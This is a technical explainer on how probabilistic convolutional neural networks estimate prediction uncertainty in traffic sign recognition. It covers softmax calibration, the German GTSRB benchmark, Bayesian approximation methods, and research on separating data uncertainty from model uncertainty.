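# Probabilistic convolutional neural networks and prediction uncertainty in traffic sign recognition

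## What does a traffic sign classifier report, and when is its score misleading?

A traffic sign classifier is a program that names the sign in a small picture cut from a camera frame. Driver assistance systems use classifiers to show the current speed limit, and automated vehicles can use them to decide how fast to drive. The most accurate classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which learn from labelled pictures which patterns go with which sign. For each picture, an ordinary CNN reports a class and a softmax score between 0 and 1. This score may differ from the actual chance that the answer is right, even though it looks like a probability.

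A probabilistic CNN is meant to give a more trustworthy measure of confidence. It produces a distribution of predictions for one image, usually by treating its weights as uncertain, and the spread of that distribution measures the system's uncertainty, which other software can then use. Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a probabilistic CNN to read speed limits for a platoon, in which one vehicle follows another under automatic control, and used its confidence to help choose how the follower should drive. Misreading a limit with low confidence slows such a system a little, but misreading one with high confidence is dangerous, and an ordinary CNN can do this quite easily.

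### From pixels to a score

The network that Gautam and colleagues used is small enough to follow step by step if we leave aside the parts that compute uncertainty. Its input is the cropped picture, which is 40 by 40 pixels with three colour values each, or 4,800 numbers. The first layer is a convolution with eight filters, each with a 3-by-3 grid of weights for every colour. The layer slides each filter across the picture, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as a slanting edge between red and white. The layer produces eight maps of 40 by 40 numbers. A second convolution runs sixteen filters over those maps, so it responds to combinations of simple patterns.

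Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each 4-by-4 block of a map. This shrinks the maps to 10 by 10 and makes the network less sensitive to the exact position of the sign in the crop. The remaining 1,600 numbers pass through layers of 256 and 128 units, where each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the previous layer. The last layer gives 43 class scores, or logits, one for each kind of sign. Training adjusts the roughly 450,000 weights, picture by picture, until the labelled class tends to get the largest score.

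A class score can be any number, including a negative one. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(z_j) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

For simplicity, suppose there are only three classes and a picture gets the scores 5, 2 and 1. Then suppose the same picture's scores are tripled to 15, 6 and 3.

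| Class | Score | Softmax | Tripled score | Softmax after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 5 | 0.94 | 15 | 0.9999 |
| Speed limit 80 | 2 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.0001 |
| No overtaking | 1 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.000006 |

The picture and the order of the classes are the same, but the doubt about the 30 sign has almost disappeared because softmax depends on the differences between scores. A lead of 3 gives "speed limit 30" odds of about 20 to 1 over "speed limit 80", while a lead of 9 gives it odds of about 8,100 to 1. An engineer could cause this change by tripling every weight in the last layer of a finished network, and its accuracy would stay the same. Bodin and Meding (2023) note this dependence on scale as a basic property of softmax in their thesis on sign recognition, *Predictive Performance and Calibration of Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time*.

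Ordinary training pushes in the same direction, even without an engineer's intervention. Training minimises a loss, a penalty that is small when the labelled class has a softmax score near 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in them. A large network has ample capacity to do this.

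Softmax also cannot answer "none of these". The scores must sum to 1 over the listed classes, so with 43 classes the highest score is always at least 1/43 and can reach 0.99, whatever the picture shows.

### The German benchmark

Most of the research on uncertainty in sign recognition uses one dataset, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe recording about 10 hours of daytime video on German roads in March, October and November 2010, using a single model of camera, and cutting out the signs. They kept 30 pictures of each physical sign, spaced evenly along the car's approach, and dropped any class with fewer than nine physical signs. That left 43 classes, with 39,209 pictures for training and 12,630 for testing. The classes vary widely in size. The rarest has 210 training pictures and the most common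 has 2,250, and speed limits make up about a third of the dataset.

The benchmark pictures vary in distance, illumination, weather, partial occlusion and rotation (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011), and the signs range from 15 pixels across to more than 200. Even so, a committee of CNNs classified 99.46% of the test pictures correctly in the 2011 competition, compared with 98.84% for the average human participant and 99.22% for the best one. A later CNN has 99.71% on the public leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik. These scores leave very little room for improvement, which *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a paper presenting a synthetic set of German signs, describes as saturation.

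Such a figure offers limited reassurance because the test set contains few physical signs. Stallkamp and colleagues put all 30 pictures of each sign on the same side of the split, so a network cannot score by recognising a particular signpost. But at 30 pictures per sign, the 12,630 test pictures come from only about 420 signs, and the rarest classes can have no more than two or three signs each. The winning committee made about 68 errors, and more than 15% of them came from one over-exposed right-of-way sign whose yellow centre had washed out.

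The larger problem is that the test signs come from the same drives and the same camera as the training signs. The benchmark has no signs recorded at night, in summer or outside Germany. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, trained compact networks, most of whose weights can only be +1 or −1, on GTSRB and tested them on German, Belgian and Chinese signs. The network that did best on German signs got 96.45% of them right, but only 88.17% of the Belgian signs and 81.50% of the Chinese ones, so its error rate on Chinese signs was about five times its rate on German signs. They had made the test easier by removing all foreign classes that GTSRB lacks, which left 23 Belgian and 15 Chinese classes, each with a German counterpart of the same meaning. The network never recognised the Chinese sign for traffic signals, which it mistook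 for the German general warning sign, an exclamation mark in a triangle.

These networks are small by design, and a full-sized CNN might lose less. But signs do differ between countries. *TSCLIP* (2024), which combines sign datasets from ten countries or regions, gives the examples of stop signs with words in the local language and "no overtaking" signs that have their own design in China and America. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes such differences in its test. When GTSRB is the target, its protocol excludes both GTSRB and all other signs from that region from training.

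Classifiers sometimes lose little accuracy on new data. In the comparisons in *Synset Signset Germany*, training on a different dataset lowered accuracy on GTSRB's images by only 1.2 percentage points. But on the synthetic signs, networks trained on other data did much worse than those trained on the synthetic signs themselves. The synthetic dataset has 211 classes, and GTSRB covers 43 of them, so a classifier trained on GTSRB will encounter signs outside its classes even in Germany.

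### When does 90% mean 90%?

Accuracy is a property of a whole test set, and a vehicle has to deal with one sign at a time. It needs a confidence, the probability a system states for its own prediction being correct. For an ordinary CNN the usual choice is the largest softmax score. Confidence is useful only if it agrees with what happens, and this agreement is called calibration. In the example that Guo and colleagues give, a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

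$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this for each value of $p$ separately, since two predictions rarely share exactly the same confidence. In practice one sorts the predictions into bins and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Here is an invented example with 1,000 sign pictures:

| Average confidence | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
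|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 800 | 776 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

A plot of accuracy against confidence, bin by bin, is a reliability diagram; for a calibrated network it follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the table down to one number. It averages the gaps and weights each by the share of pictures in its bin:

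$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of pictures in bin $m$ and $n$ the number of pictures in all. For the table this gives 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.034.

The last row is probably the one to worry about, even though its gap is the smallest. A confidence of 0.99 implies 8 errors in 800 pictures, but the network made 24, three times as many, all in the group that a vehicle would accept without further checks. ECE weights differences in probability, and near the top of the scale a tiny difference can mean several times the expected number of errors.

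Bodin and Meding list further criticisms of ECE. It is calculated only from the probability of the predicted class, not from the rest of the distribution. Its value depends on the number of bins. Accurate networks put most of their predictions in the highest bin, so the results for the other bins are based on only a few images. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can also cancel out.

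A calibrated classifier can still be useless. For example, a classifier could ignore the image, always answer with the most common GTSRB class, and always report a confidence of just under 6%, that class's share of the images. It would be calibrated because it would be right about 6% of the time.

The Brier score avoids that trap, because it rewards calibration and informative answers together. For one picture it is

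$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} (p_j - y_j)^2$$

where $p_j$ is the probability given to class $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. One then averages over the pictures, and lower is better. In the softmax example, if the sign really is a 30, the original scores earn 0.007 and the tripled ones practically 0. If it is an 80, they earn 1.79 and 2.00. Tripling thus wins a little when the answer is right and loses much more when it is wrong. It pays only if the sign turns out to be a 30 more than about 33 times for each time it turns out to be an 80. A system that wants a low Brier score does best, on average, by stating the probability it actually has grounds for.

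Guo and colleagues compared the calibration of an old 5-layer CNN and a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's average confidence matched its accuracy. They found that calibration got worse with depth and width, though they did not claim to have shown the cause. Neither network classifies traffic signs, and the pattern does not always hold. *VOLTA* (2026) cites later work in which newer designs, including vision transformers, combined high accuracy with good calibration.

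Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen to fit a set of held-out pictures. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that accuracy does not change, since the order of the classes stays the same. Guo and colleagues state that the method assumes the held-out pictures and the test pictures come from the same distribution. If the temperature is fitted on German daytime pictures, the adjusted scores indicate how far to trust the network on similar pictures, but they may be misleading for Chinese signs or at night.

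### What is the network unsure about?

A network can give identical softmax scores, split evenly between "speed limit 30" and "speed limit 80", to two pictures that call for different responses. One picture may be so small that the digits have run together, in which case the car can wait until it is closer. The other may be sharp but show a type of sign that was missing from the training set, so a closer view may not help.

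Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the image itself, through problems such as sensor noise, blur or darkness. More training images do not remove it, because the information is missing from the image being classified. It also affects people. In the human test on GTSRB, more than 70% of the best participant's errors were on speed limit signs, typically at a resolution too low to tell the digits apart.

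Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which weights are right. Many settings of the weights fit the training pictures about equally well, but they may give different answers on a picture unlike any in the training set. More training data of the relevant kind would reduce this uncertainty. Kendall and Gal argue that data uncertainty is often more useful to model with the very large training sets of computer vision, because so much data leaves little doubt about the weights. They add that data uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs outside the training data. Identifying them requires model uncertainty, which the softmax scores of an ordinary network do not necessarily capture.

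Distribution shift is a difference between the data met in use and the data used for training. It is a property of the pictures, whether or not a network's output reflects it. A single picture unlike the training data is called an out-of-distribution input. Model uncertainty should rise on such a picture, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will. One can also look for shift by comparing new pictures with the training set, without relying on the classifier's confidence.

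Five pictures make useful test cases for any method meant to measure uncertainty. The table shows how a well-behaved system trained on GTSRB should respond to each.

| Picture | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sign, blurred | High | Low | Small |
| Familiar sign, very dark | High | Raised | Moderate |
| Sign of an unseen class | Low, if sharp | High | Large |
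| Object that is no sign | Low, if sharp | High | Large |
| Deliberately altered sign | Low, if sharp | High | Possibly tiny |

The blurred sign is the simplest case, because GTSRB contains many motion-blurred images, from which a network can learn how blur relates to error. Darkness creates data uncertainty because some of the sign's detail can't be recovered. It also creates model uncertainty because GTSRB was filmed by day, so signs at night are unlike the training images. Better night images in training would reduce only the model uncertainty.

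Bodin and Meding kept one class of signs out of training, and all the models they tested gave more spread-out predictions on it than on familiar signs, which is somewhat encouraging. The software that finds signs in the camera frame can also mistake another object, such as a round advertisement, for a sign and pass it to the classifier. Such an object should be the easiest case to flag because it can differ from the training pictures in every respect, but an ordinary CNN must still give it one of the 43 sign names.

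An altered sign differs from the other cases because somebody has chosen the change to cause an error. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. The alteration may be a few stickers, or a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice, and the attacker can keep adjusting it until the network gives the wrong class with a high score. A system should be unsure here, but the attacker can choose an alteration that leaves its uncertainty low. One response is to try to prove, for a given picture, that no change below a certain size can alter the network's answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a yearly contest between programs that attempt such proofs, and its data still include German, Belgian and Chinese signs. Such a proof covers only changes up to the stated size in the pictures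 that were checked, so it does not cover a large sticker or any sign the car has yet to meet.

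## How does a probabilistic CNN compute its uncertainty?

An ordinary CNN always gives the same answer for the same image because each weight has a single value after training. A probabilistic CNN gets a spread of answers by running the image through several versions of the network with different weights. Researchers produce those versions in different ways and disagree about what the spread means.

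### Averaging over the weights

Training picks one setting of the roughly 450,000 weights in the small sign network, although many other settings would fit the training pictures about as well. Bayesian statistics has a rule for using all of them. It starts from a prior, $p(w)$, which gives every setting $w$ a probability before any data come in and usually favours small weights. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the settings that predict the training labels well. The result is the posterior:

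$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

where $D$ is the training set. Given a new picture $x$, each setting assigns its own probability to a label $y$. The prediction is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose only three settings existed, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they gave "speed limit 30" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The integral would then be the sum 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65. A network that used only the most probable setting would output 0.9.

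Nobody can compute the sum for a real network. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have about 135,000 digits. Algebra doesn't give an exact answer either. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that the form of a neural network does not allow exact integration. This also rules out computing the posterior exactly, because $p(D)$ is itself an integral over all the weights.

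The way out is to take $T$ settings and average their answers:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t)$$

The result depends on how the settings $w_t$ are drawn. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws them from the posterior itself, at least in the long run. It proposes moves from one setting to another and accepts or rejects each move according to a ratio of posterior probabilities. $p(D)$ cancels in this ratio, so it doesn't have to be computed. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, calls this method the gold standard but considers it practical mainly for small models. Each proposed move requires at least one evaluation of the network on the training data, and the method needs many moves to produce enough independent samples. Work on images mostly uses one of three substitutes that need less computation: Monte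 Carlo dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles.

A network with a distribution over its weights is called a Bayesian neural network, which many papers shorten to BNN. In papers on sign recognition, BNN may instead stand for binarised neural network, which has no such distribution. Postovan and Erașcu tested binarised networks on Belgian and Chinese signs.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout, an older remedy for overfitting, switches off a random selection of units for each training picture so that the network can't come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training and scale the weights to compensate, but in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on.

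At prediction time, the program randomly switches off some units, runs the picture through the rest of the network, and records the softmax scores. It repeats this with a new random selection each time. In the 256-unit layer of the small sign network, a dropout rate of one half would remove about 128 units on each pass. The average of the scores over all passes is the prediction, and the differences between passes show how much the prediction depends on particular units. The method doesn't change training, so anyone can apply it to a classifier already trained with dropout.

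Gal and Ghahramani gave this method a theoretical basis by proving that training with dropout before every weight layer, together with the usual penalty on large weights, approximately fits a distribution over the weights to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A deep Gaussian process is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. On this account, a dropout network already does approximate Bayesian inference, but ordinary practice discards the information this gives about uncertainty.

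In one of their experiments, they trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and asked for predictions well beyond the training period. At a point far from the data, the network with dropout switched off gave a senseless value and no indication of uncertainty. Leaving dropout on didn't correct the value, but the wide spread between passes showed that it was uncertain.

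In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell are sceptical of the Bayesian reading of dropout. They argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas engineers often set the dropout rate by hand. At a fixed rate of one half, the same share of units drops out whether the network trained on a thousand pictures or a million. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an average over many networks that share weights. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) survey methods for driving in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*. They note that a network can tune the rate during training, which partly answers the objection, and that engineers apply dropout only to some of the deeper layers, which departs from the conditions of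 the original proof.

### A Gaussian for every weight

Variational inference represents the uncertainty about each weight explicitly. It searches a simple family of distributions over the weights for the one closest to the posterior. In Bayes by Backprop, the version by Blundell and colleagues, every weight has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Training adjusts both, so the small sign network would have about 900,000 numbers to learn instead of 450,000.

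A training step begins with random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian, one value per weight. The program sets each weight to

$$w = \mu + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

and runs the training pictures through the resulting network. It computes the cost, works out how the cost would change with each $\mu$ and each $\sigma$, and moves both a little in the direction that lowers it. Writing the weight in this form keeps the randomness in $\epsilon$, so ordinary backpropagation can pass through to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. (In practice the program stores a number $\rho$ and computes $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, which keeps the standard deviation positive.)

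The cost has two parts:

$$\mathcal{F} = \text{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big]$$

Here $q(w)$ is the learned distribution. The right-hand term is small when networks drawn from $q$ predict the training labels well. The left-hand term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. Minimising the sum brings $q$ as close to the posterior as the chosen family allows, without requiring $p(D)$.

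With a standard Gaussian as the prior, a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the divergence. A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 1.8, and one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.8. A weight therefore becomes large or precise only if this improves the fit term by more than it adds to the divergence. The fit term is a sum over all training pictures, while the divergence does not depend on their number, so more data generally narrow the weight distributions, which reduces model uncertainty. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the divergence for a Gaussian prior centred on zero as acting like the usual penalty on large weights, applied to the means.

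To make a prediction, the program draws $T$ complete sets of weights, runs the picture through the network with each set, and averages the results. *Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes a faster method for CNNs, in which each layer runs two convolutions, one for the mean of its output and one for the variance, and then samples the output instead of the weights. The paper's networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones of the same design. The largest, a VGG network, reached 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 85% for the ordinary version. On CIFAR-100 it reached 45%, compared with 48%.

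This method can most clearly be called Bayesian, because it has a prior and explicitly approximates the posterior. But the approximation crudely treats all the weights as independent. Suppose only the sum of two weights affects the network's predictions, so that one can rise if the other falls. The true posterior is then a long, narrow ridge. A pair of independent Gaussians has to fit inside the ridge's width, so it leaves out most of the length. Klein therefore warns that such approximations tend to underestimate the posterior's uncertainty.

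If the standard deviations start too large, the network soon gives every class a similar probability and may never recover. Klein suggests taking the initial means from an ordinary trained network, starting the standard deviations small, and scaling down the divergence term in the loss. He calls this scaling one of the most sensitive settings. Once an engineer has tuned it to get good results, the spread of the weights partly reflects the tuning and is no longer quite the quantity that Bayes' rule defines.

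### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several ordinary networks on the same task, five by default, and average their softmax scores, without using distributions over weights. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the training pictures in a different order. Because training can end at many different sets of weights, this was enough to make the networks differ usefully.

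Giving each network its own random resample of the training set, a common technique with other kinds of model, made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct pictures, and neural networks usually do better with more data. Training can also include pictures slightly altered to raise the loss, which smooths the predictions around the training examples.

The paper presents ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Arnez and colleagues agree that ensembles are usually called non-Bayesian, but observe that an ensemble's average prediction has the same form as the sampled version of the predictive integral. One can regard the trained networks as draws from different regions of high posterior probability. This argument is weakened by the fact that nothing in the training makes the networks land in each region as often as the posterior would require. Klein,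 Selker and colleagues (2025) take the stricter view that both dropout and ensembles give up the formal foundations that variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo retain.

| | Monte Carlo dropout | Bayes by Backprop | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in training | None, if the network already uses dropout | Learns a mean and a spread per weight | Trains the network several times |
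| At prediction | Repeated passes with random units off | Repeated passes with sampled weights | One pass through each network |
| Numbers to store, if one network has 450,000 weights | 450,000 | 900,000 | 2,250,000 for five |
| Bayesian? | Its inventors derive it that way; others doubt it | Yes, approximately | Usually not, though it resembles the integral |

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues caution that even exact Bayesian averaging does not guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates when the images come from a different source than the training set. It averages over the possible weights of a single network design, and all of the resulting networks may be wrong about an unfamiliar sign.

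### From many answers to two numbers

Whichever method produced them, there are now $T$ lists of 43 probabilities for one picture, and a vehicle needs something simpler. The usual summary relies on Shannon entropy, which measures how widely a distribution is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, ln 2 = 0.693 for an even split between two classes, and ln 43 = 3.76 for an even split over all 43 GTSRB classes.

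Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar p$. Expected entropy reverses the order of the steps: it takes the entropy of each pass separately and then averages. Mutual information is the difference between them:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p_t)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

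Expected entropy is meant to capture data uncertainty, which remains within each version of the network. Mutual information is meant to capture model uncertainty, because it is zero when all versions give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, credits the formal version of this split to Depeweg and colleagues in 2018 and describes the split as standard for finding unfamiliar inputs and choosing which new examples to label.

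For example, a probabilistic CNN might process three pictures of a "speed limit 30" sign several times each. Every pass over a blurred picture gives 50% to "30" and 50% to "80". Half the passes over a picture taken in unfamiliar conditions give 99% to "30" and 1% to "80", and the other half give the reverse. Every pass over the third picture gives 99% to "80", the wrong sign.

| Picture | Averaged prediction, "30" / "80" | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
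|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 50 / 50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 50 / 50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Misread | 1 / 99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is the same for the blurred picture and the unfamiliar one, so no calculation on the average alone can distinguish them. Mutual information can, because it is calculated from the separate passes. On the misread picture, however, both measures are close to zero. They depend only on the network's outputs, so if every sampled version has learned the same mistake, the measures can't reveal it, and running more passes would not help.

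The low expected entropy of the unfamiliar picture is poor evidence that the image is clear, because the passes contradict each other and so at least half of them are confidently wrong. A sign photographed in the dark could easily produce such confident but conflicting predictions in a network trained on daytime images. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate the two uncertainties together, warns against treating a low value as certainty that there is no data uncertainty.

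Mutual information also depends on the number of passes, and a single pass always gives zero. If each pass on the unfamiliar picture is equally likely to give either answer, five passes will all agree about once in 16 tries, and the software will then rate the picture as completely familiar. The mutual information from $T$ passes also can't exceed $\ln T$, which is 1.61 nats for an ensemble of five. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) derives which combinations of the two uncertainties a finite set of samples can reach. In tests by Klein and colleagues on pictures of digits and clothing, expected entropy was stable with few samples, but mutual information needed many more, especially on pictures unlike the training data.

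Variance, computed separately for each class, can be used instead of entropy. For "speed limit 30" the total variance is $\bar p(1 - \bar p)$, or 0.25 for both the blurred and the unfamiliar picture. For the blurred picture, all of it is variance within the passes, while for the unfamiliar one, 0.01 is within the passes and 0.24 is between them. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers variance partly because it works label by label. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) keeps mutual information but splits it approximately into one contribution per class. Either method lets the software detect that the doubt is between 30 and 80, which calls for a different response from doubt between two warning signs.

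### Letting the network learn the noise

Sampling the weights is a way to get at model uncertainty. For data uncertainty, Kendall and Gal gave the network an extra output. Besides a score $f_c$ for each class, it produces a noise level $\sigma_c$ for that score, and both depend on the picture. Before the softmax, the program adds random noise of that size to the scores, many times over, and averages the resulting probabilities. The loss for a picture whose labelled class is $c$ is then

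$$-\log \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}\big(f + \sigma\,\epsilon_t\big)_c$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is again a draw from a standard Gaussian. The program runs the picture through the network once and repeats only this last step, so the additional work is small.

The network learns each picture's noise level $\sigma$ from its effect on the loss, without needing labels for it. Suppose a picture has a score of 5 for "30" and 2 for "80", ignoring the other classes. Without noise, "30" gets a probability of 95%, and the loss is 0.05 if the label is "30" and 3.05 if it is "80". With a noise level of 3 on both scores, "30" gets about 74% on average, and the losses become roughly 0.30 and 1.35. Noise thus adds 0.25 to the loss when the network is right and subtracts 1.70 when it is wrong, so it lowers the average loss if the network misreads more than about one in eight such pictures. Training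 therefore tends to raise $\sigma$ for blurred or distant signs and lower it for sharp ones. Kendall and Gal describe this effect as learned attenuation, because pictures with a high noise level have less influence on the rest of the training.

To estimate both kinds of uncertainty, the network combines the extra output with Monte Carlo dropout. Each pass then uses its own weights and produces its own noise levels.

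*Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* repeats three objections that earlier work raised to the extra output: it describes the variability of the scores rather than of the probabilities, the variance of a class label already follows from its probability, and independent noise on each score leaves out correlations between classes. The second is probably the most serious for sign recognition, because an ordinary softmax can already give 50/50 for a blurred sign. Kendall and Gal themselves concede that any classifier has uncertainty that varies with its input. Klein considers the extra output suited to regression, where the answer is a quantity such as distance and the network would otherwise have no way to express noise.

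Arnez and colleagues point out that the network learns its noise levels from the training data, so these levels may be wrong for a picture with more noise than any in that data. A network trained on GTSRB's daytime recordings, for example, would have to estimate the noise level of a sign at night without having trained on any night pictures.

### Do the two numbers measure different things?

Splitting uncertainty into two numbers is useful only if each number reflects its own source of uncertainty. Several studies since 2024 have tested whether it does.

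The most thorough of them is *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024). They reimplemented nineteen methods and reported results for eighteen of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Twelve of the methods yield a distribution of predictions, including Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and a network that combines dropout with a learned noise level. For these twelve, they split the uncertainty by the entropy formula and measured the rank correlation between the two parts, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, and on CIFAR-10 eleven of the twelve methods reached 0.93 or more, so in practice the two parts ranked the images in much the same order.

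Bayes by Backprop, which was not among the twelve, has shown the same pattern. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the two uncertainties of a Bayes by Backprop model had a rank correlation of 0.91, even though the study used a separate method for each.

Softmax may be part of the reason that blur raises mutual information, the measure of model uncertainty. Suppose different samples of the weights move one class's lead over another up or down by 1 logit. If the classes are otherwise tied, the passes give the first class 73% and 27%, and mutual information is 0.11 nats. If the first class leads with 99%, the same movement gives it 99.6% and 97.3%, and mutual information is only 0.005 nats. The weights are equally uncertain in both cases. Blur that reduces such a lead to a tie would therefore raise mutual information about twentyfold, even if the network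 was trained on thousands of blurred signs.

Some of the correlation between the two uncertainties is real. Mucsányi and colleagues note that ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous images, so a network has learned less about them and should be less sure of its weights there. They estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) reports a similar average correlation, 0.42, across 13 datasets for which the true uncertainties are available. A method that reported no correlation would therefore be suspect, but both figures are well below 0.9.

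In the same benchmark, methods whose two uncertainty estimates overlapped no more than they should could still be poor at estimating either uncertainty, so a low correlation is not enough. Estimates of model uncertainty followed the true variance of the posterior relatively well, but they were poor at showing how much worse a prediction was than the best possible one for that input, which is closer to what matters for a vehicle. A method could also rank familiar inputs well without reacting to unfamiliar ones. The two methods with the best estimates on white wines, which were familiar, barely changed their model uncertainty on the unfamiliar red wines.

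Other critics object to mutual information itself, however it is computed. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* lists problems that Wimmer and colleagues identified in 2023, including that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance. A fourth picture added to the three-picture example shows this. Suppose its passes give "30" every probability from 0 to 1 equally often, as if the network had no information. The averaged prediction is again 50/50, but mutual information is only 0.19 nats, against 0.64 for the unfamiliar picture, where each pass gave one answer or the other a probability near 1. The paper reports that class-wise variance avoids these problems. However, a variance computed from badly chosen samples will still be misleading.

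Another response is to stop deriving both numbers from the same set of passes. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the softmax output of an ordinary network with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a picture's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The rank correlation between the two numbers fell to 0.15. This is the most encouraging result in their study, but they had fitted the Mahalanobis method to the same type and severity of image corruption that they then used to test it. Its advantage at spotting corrupted pictures disappeared at the next level of severity.

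*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses separate parameters to learn data uncertainty and model uncertainty. It cites a recent proof that no function of the predictive distribution can distinguish the two, so that distribution alone can't show whether a picture is blurred or unfamiliar. The method therefore trains the measure of data uncertainty on outside evidence of ambiguity. In one sweep of the training settings, the correlation between the two uncertainties was only about 0.2, but model uncertainty also had almost no correlation with the network's errors (between 0.007 and 0.026). The two may therefore be well separated because model uncertainty contains very little information.

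Outside evidence of this kind usually comes from several people labelling the same item, because their disagreement shows how ambiguous it is. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested how much this evidence matters on a text dataset. The correlation between estimated data uncertainty and the reference values fell from 0.79 to 0.36 when the component trained specifically on data uncertainty was removed, while model uncertainty was unaffected. Disagreement among the sampled networks could not replace disagreement among people. GTSRB has only one label per picture, so a sign recognition team would have to collect more labels before using this approach.

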